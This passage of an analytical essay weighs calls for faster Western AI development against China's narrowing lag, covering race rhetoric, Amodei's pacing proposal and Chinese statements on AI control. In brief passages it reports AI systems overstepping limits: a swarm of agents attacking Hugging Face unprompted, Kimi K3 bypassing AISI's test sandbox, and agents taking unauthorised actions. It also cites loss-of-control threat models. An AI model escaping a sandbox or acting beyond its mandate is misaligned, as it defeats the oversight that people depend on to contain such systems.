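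Withholding also harms Britain, and increasingly so as Chinese science improves. The committee itself called China "a world-leading science power" and said that British firms wanted access to its innovations. In fields where Chinese laboratories are ahead, a British university that ends a partnership may lose more knowledge than it protects. The case for withholding is strongest where Britain has something that China lacks and would find hard to reproduce, such as GCHQ's work on encryption. Probably few things meet that test, and Keast-Butler did not say in the lecture what they are, though GCHQ is better placed than most to identify them.

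## Does a shrinking lead mean the West should go faster?

A shrinking lead is not in itself a reason to hurry. If the West will lose its lead whatever it does, speed may achieve little. If China keeps up partly by copying American models, faster American progress gives it more to copy. Keast-Butler's call to go "as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide open" depends on several other claims, most of which she did not state.

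### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The UK and its allies are ahead in technology and data.
2. Their lead is shrinking.
3. Losing it would harm their security.
4. Action now can preserve it, and later action might not.
5. So they should act urgently.

Keast-Butler stated the first two claims and left her audience to infer the next two. The first two are roughly right for AI models, since most estimates in 2026 put China two to eight months behind, and most of those estimates had fallen. In factory robots and highly cited research, the allies have no lead over China.

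She hardly argued for the third claim. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, some awkward questions that apply equally to her: on which capabilities does a country need to lead, by how much, and for how long, and how does a small advantage in AI models turn into military domination? Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter attack, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be harmful.

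The fourth claim matters most, because a closing window suggests a permanent loss. Thirteen days before the lecture, Anthropic used the same image in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), writing that the chance to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months "will not necessarily remain open for long". It also called "race" a misleading word, because the competition has no finish line. But if there is no finish line, a country that falls behind can catch up, as China has been doing.

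Anthropic argues for urgency on the grounds that advantages in AI compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments, and its models then help build their successors. If so, a country that falls behind now may never recover. But the American lead should then be growing by itself, since the United States has both better models and far more chips. Anthropic says it isn't because Chinese developers get around the chip controls and train their models on American models' answers. That explanation supports stopping both practices rather than developing AI faster.

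None of the five steps covers the downsides of going faster. If hurrying makes accidents or war more likely, the conclusion could be wrong even if the first four claims are true.

### Faster at what?

Most of Keast-Butler's requests were about defence. In ThePrint's text, she told businesses to take "immediate action" on cyber security and to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. She asked households to replace passwords with passkeys and invited technology companies to work with GCHQ. She did not mention export controls or ask AI companies to release models sooner. Her line about driving advancements "at the speed of the frontier" comes closest to a call for faster development, but she was talking about joint work with the intelligence agencies.

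The phrase "as fast as we can" could support at least three policies, which differ in how well they would work if China caught up anyway.

| Response | Who can do most about it | If the allies can keep their lead | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI development | American companies | The strongest models stay in allied hands | The economic gains remain, but most of the security advantage goes |
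| Better defences | British government, businesses and households | Attacks do less damage | The defences become more valuable, because attackers have better tools |
| Slowing the rival | The American and Dutch governments | The lead lasts longer | The allies gain time to prepare |

Most of what Keast-Butler asked for was better defences, which make sense even if she is wrong about the narrowing window. A hospital that fixes its software is safer whether the next attacker uses a Chinese model or an American one. Even the AI-run national cyber defence that GCHQ is planning needs models only about as good as the attackers'.

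Slowing China can be worthwhile even if it eventually catches up. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thought the critical period for the balance of power would come between 2026 and 2030, so controls that held until then would have served their purpose. The argument depends heavily on his dates. If the critical period comes later, China may by then have its own supply of chips and less reason to cooperate.

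Faster development depends most on keeping the lead. It is also the policy over which Britain has the least control.

### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Because an American company built it first, defenders had a head start. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

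This is good evidence that a lead of a few months can improve security, but the benefit came from Anthropic's decision to give the model to defenders before selling it widely. A company that rushed to market would have wasted the lead.

Influence over rules and standards is another reason. Anthropic expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape how others develop and use it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made a more nationalist version of this argument in 2026. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard, which, taken literally, rules out Britain too. Having the best models doesn't guarantee influence, however, since many countries may prefer cheap Chinese models they can download and adapt.

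Amodei's main argument for a lead is that it gives companies time to work on safety. He told ChinaTalk that if American companies were two years ahead, they could perhaps spend six months making sure their systems were safe and still be in front. If the two sides were level, neither would dare to pause. He saw two ways to stay ahead, holding back the rival or moving faster, and preferred to rely on the first because moving faster leaves less time to be careful.

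His calculation doesn't work with America's actual lead. Subtracting six months from a two-year lead leaves eighteen months, but subtracting them from a lead of two to eight months leaves two at best. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

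In September 2026 Amodei changed his emphasis. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly while keeping the American lead. He said AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

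His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

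Keast-Butler called for speed because the lead was shrinking, but *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". If a small lead and a large one both call for speed, the size of the lead doesn't really decide the matter. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should be able to say how large it must be before they would slow down, and Amodei did give a number in 2025.

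### What if America slowed down?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that China would keep its present speed and take the lead if the US slowed down. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding just behind the leader, who meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. Chinese developers save effort when they train their models on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, or buy the same training data later at a lower price.

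ChinaTalk starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation roughly halves the American lead. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of safety tests, the usual assumption is that a seven-month lead over China would fall to one. But Chinese companies would also go six months without new American models to learn from, so ChinaTalk suggests the balance might hardly change. If half of China's progress came from learning from American models, Chinese companies would, as a rough guess, gain three months on the models Americans had released, reducing the lead in public models to four months.

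Holding back model releases would not address Amodei's concern about AI that builds better AI, because companies could keep improving their models in private. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in research, would address it more directly. ChinaTalk expects that America would lose much of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. Each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall less far behind than one might expect.

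The estimate of distillation's effect is already fragile and may also become outdated. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new protections have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. But if Chinese companies advance by copying American models, faster American progress speeds them up too, so it is a poor way to widen the lead.

### Does talk of a race create one?

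*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. The abstract gives corner-cutting as one danger. Talk alone can do harm because each government watches the other. If Washington believes that Beijing is racing, it may drop safety rules to save time. Beijing then sees Washington hurrying and has a reason to do the same, even if it had not planned to.

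In a 2025 passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. He wrote that the real race was between companies, based mostly in the United States, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people.

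A Transformer article based on research Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote supports this with Chinese planning documents. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has also not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

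The best reply is that China could be dangerous without wanting AGI. The Chinese state could use a model that is good at finding software flaws even if its makers only wanted a better factory assistant. Anthropic also argues that faster adoption could give China an advantage even with slightly weaker models. These are strong arguments against the view that Chinese AI is harmless, but they support better defences and wider adoption more than a rush to build the next model.

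Chinese aims may also be changing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in November that leaders of Chinese AI companies were openly discussing AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". It seemed to him that these companies took AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer itself traces American fears to that plan. The West did not invent the rivalry, and China would still have had this ambition if London and Washington had said nothing. But countries can compete without abandoning safety, and how they talk about the competition can affect whether they abandon it. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that America's new AI plan, which opens with a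 race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, thought that the United States and China had not begun an AGI race. A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", but warned that the United States could provoke it into a race. They see three dangers in a race: America might lose, it might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI.

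The danger of war comes partly from poor measurement. Governments can use satellites to count missiles and aircraft, but not to measure AI capability. Two governments could each believe they were ahead and enter a crisis expecting to win. Public estimates of the lag differ by several months, and secret ones may be no better. Amodei would presumably reply that a large, obvious lead is safer than a close contest. That may be true once a country has such a lead, but a rival that sees it coming has a strong reason to act first.

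People also disagree about whether the United States needs an agreement with China before it regulates its AI companies. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that Washington leaves its companies unregulated largely because of China, so an agreement with Beijing has to come first. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks companies use China as an excuse. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests the United States could regulate alone and probably stay ahead, which is a reason not to wait for an agreement.

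Keast-Butler avoided part of this problem by leaving the word "race" to the news agencies.

### What China says about rivalry and control

The Chinese foreign ministry rejected the idea of a contest on 5 June 2026, nine days after the lecture. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*. She was answering a question from the state broadcaster CCTV about Western media reports of a US-China race, and did not mention Keast-Butler. A friendly question lets a ministry say what it wants to say, so her answer is good evidence of China's public position but not of its plans.

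The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces Chinese officials' concern about losing control of AI to a safety framework issued in September 2024. The framework said nobody could rule out future AI that copied itself, acquired outside resources and competed with people for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

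The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop unintended goals and could threaten human survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website eleven days later.

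According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But it may reflect only the journal's view. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

Qing Yuan's essay did not propose slowing down. It blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for setting up small clubs outside the United Nations. It recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief, public health and climate warnings. It also calls for sharing tools that detect AI risks and trace software flaws.

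China was much less friendly when Americans proposed a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, the state newspaper *China Daily* called the companies' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and *Global Times* called them a "Cold War playbook", CNA reported. The criticism was partly fair, since Amodei does want to preserve the American lead. Still, on 15 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

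### Is there room for an agreement?

Each government fears the other's AI as well as AI in general. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, two months before the NCSC gave a similar warning about China. Fear of a rival's AI pushes both to go faster, but they also have a reason to cooperate, because a system that escapes its makers' control could harm either country.

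The US and China have made a modest start. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Before meeting Xi that month, Trump had ruled out negotiating limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). But after they met again in November, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record added little detail.

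An incident channel is a sensible place to begin, because neither side has to give up a lead or reveal how its best models work. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, an American think tank, said before the September summit that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it. A joint limit on the pace of development would be much harder, because each government would need to know what the other's companies were training in private. Amodei has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

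Either side can say it is afraid without giving anything up, and each proposes a remedy that suits it. Qing Yuan wants an end to export controls that hold China back, while Amodei wants pacing that keeps America ahead. China's warnings are somewhat more credible because they have appeared in official frameworks since 2024, and because the *Qiushi* essay addressed a domestic audience in the Party's own journal. They don't yet show that Beijing would make sacrifices. According to Anthropic, a competitor, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results in 2025. More published results, or prompt incident reports through the new channel, would be better evidence than further warnings.

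Britain could help provide that evidence, because AISI tests both American and Chinese models. In August, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or closed environment, in which the institute was testing it. The institute has also recorded unauthorised actions by agents running on American models, so it can show each government that its own country's models have the problem too.
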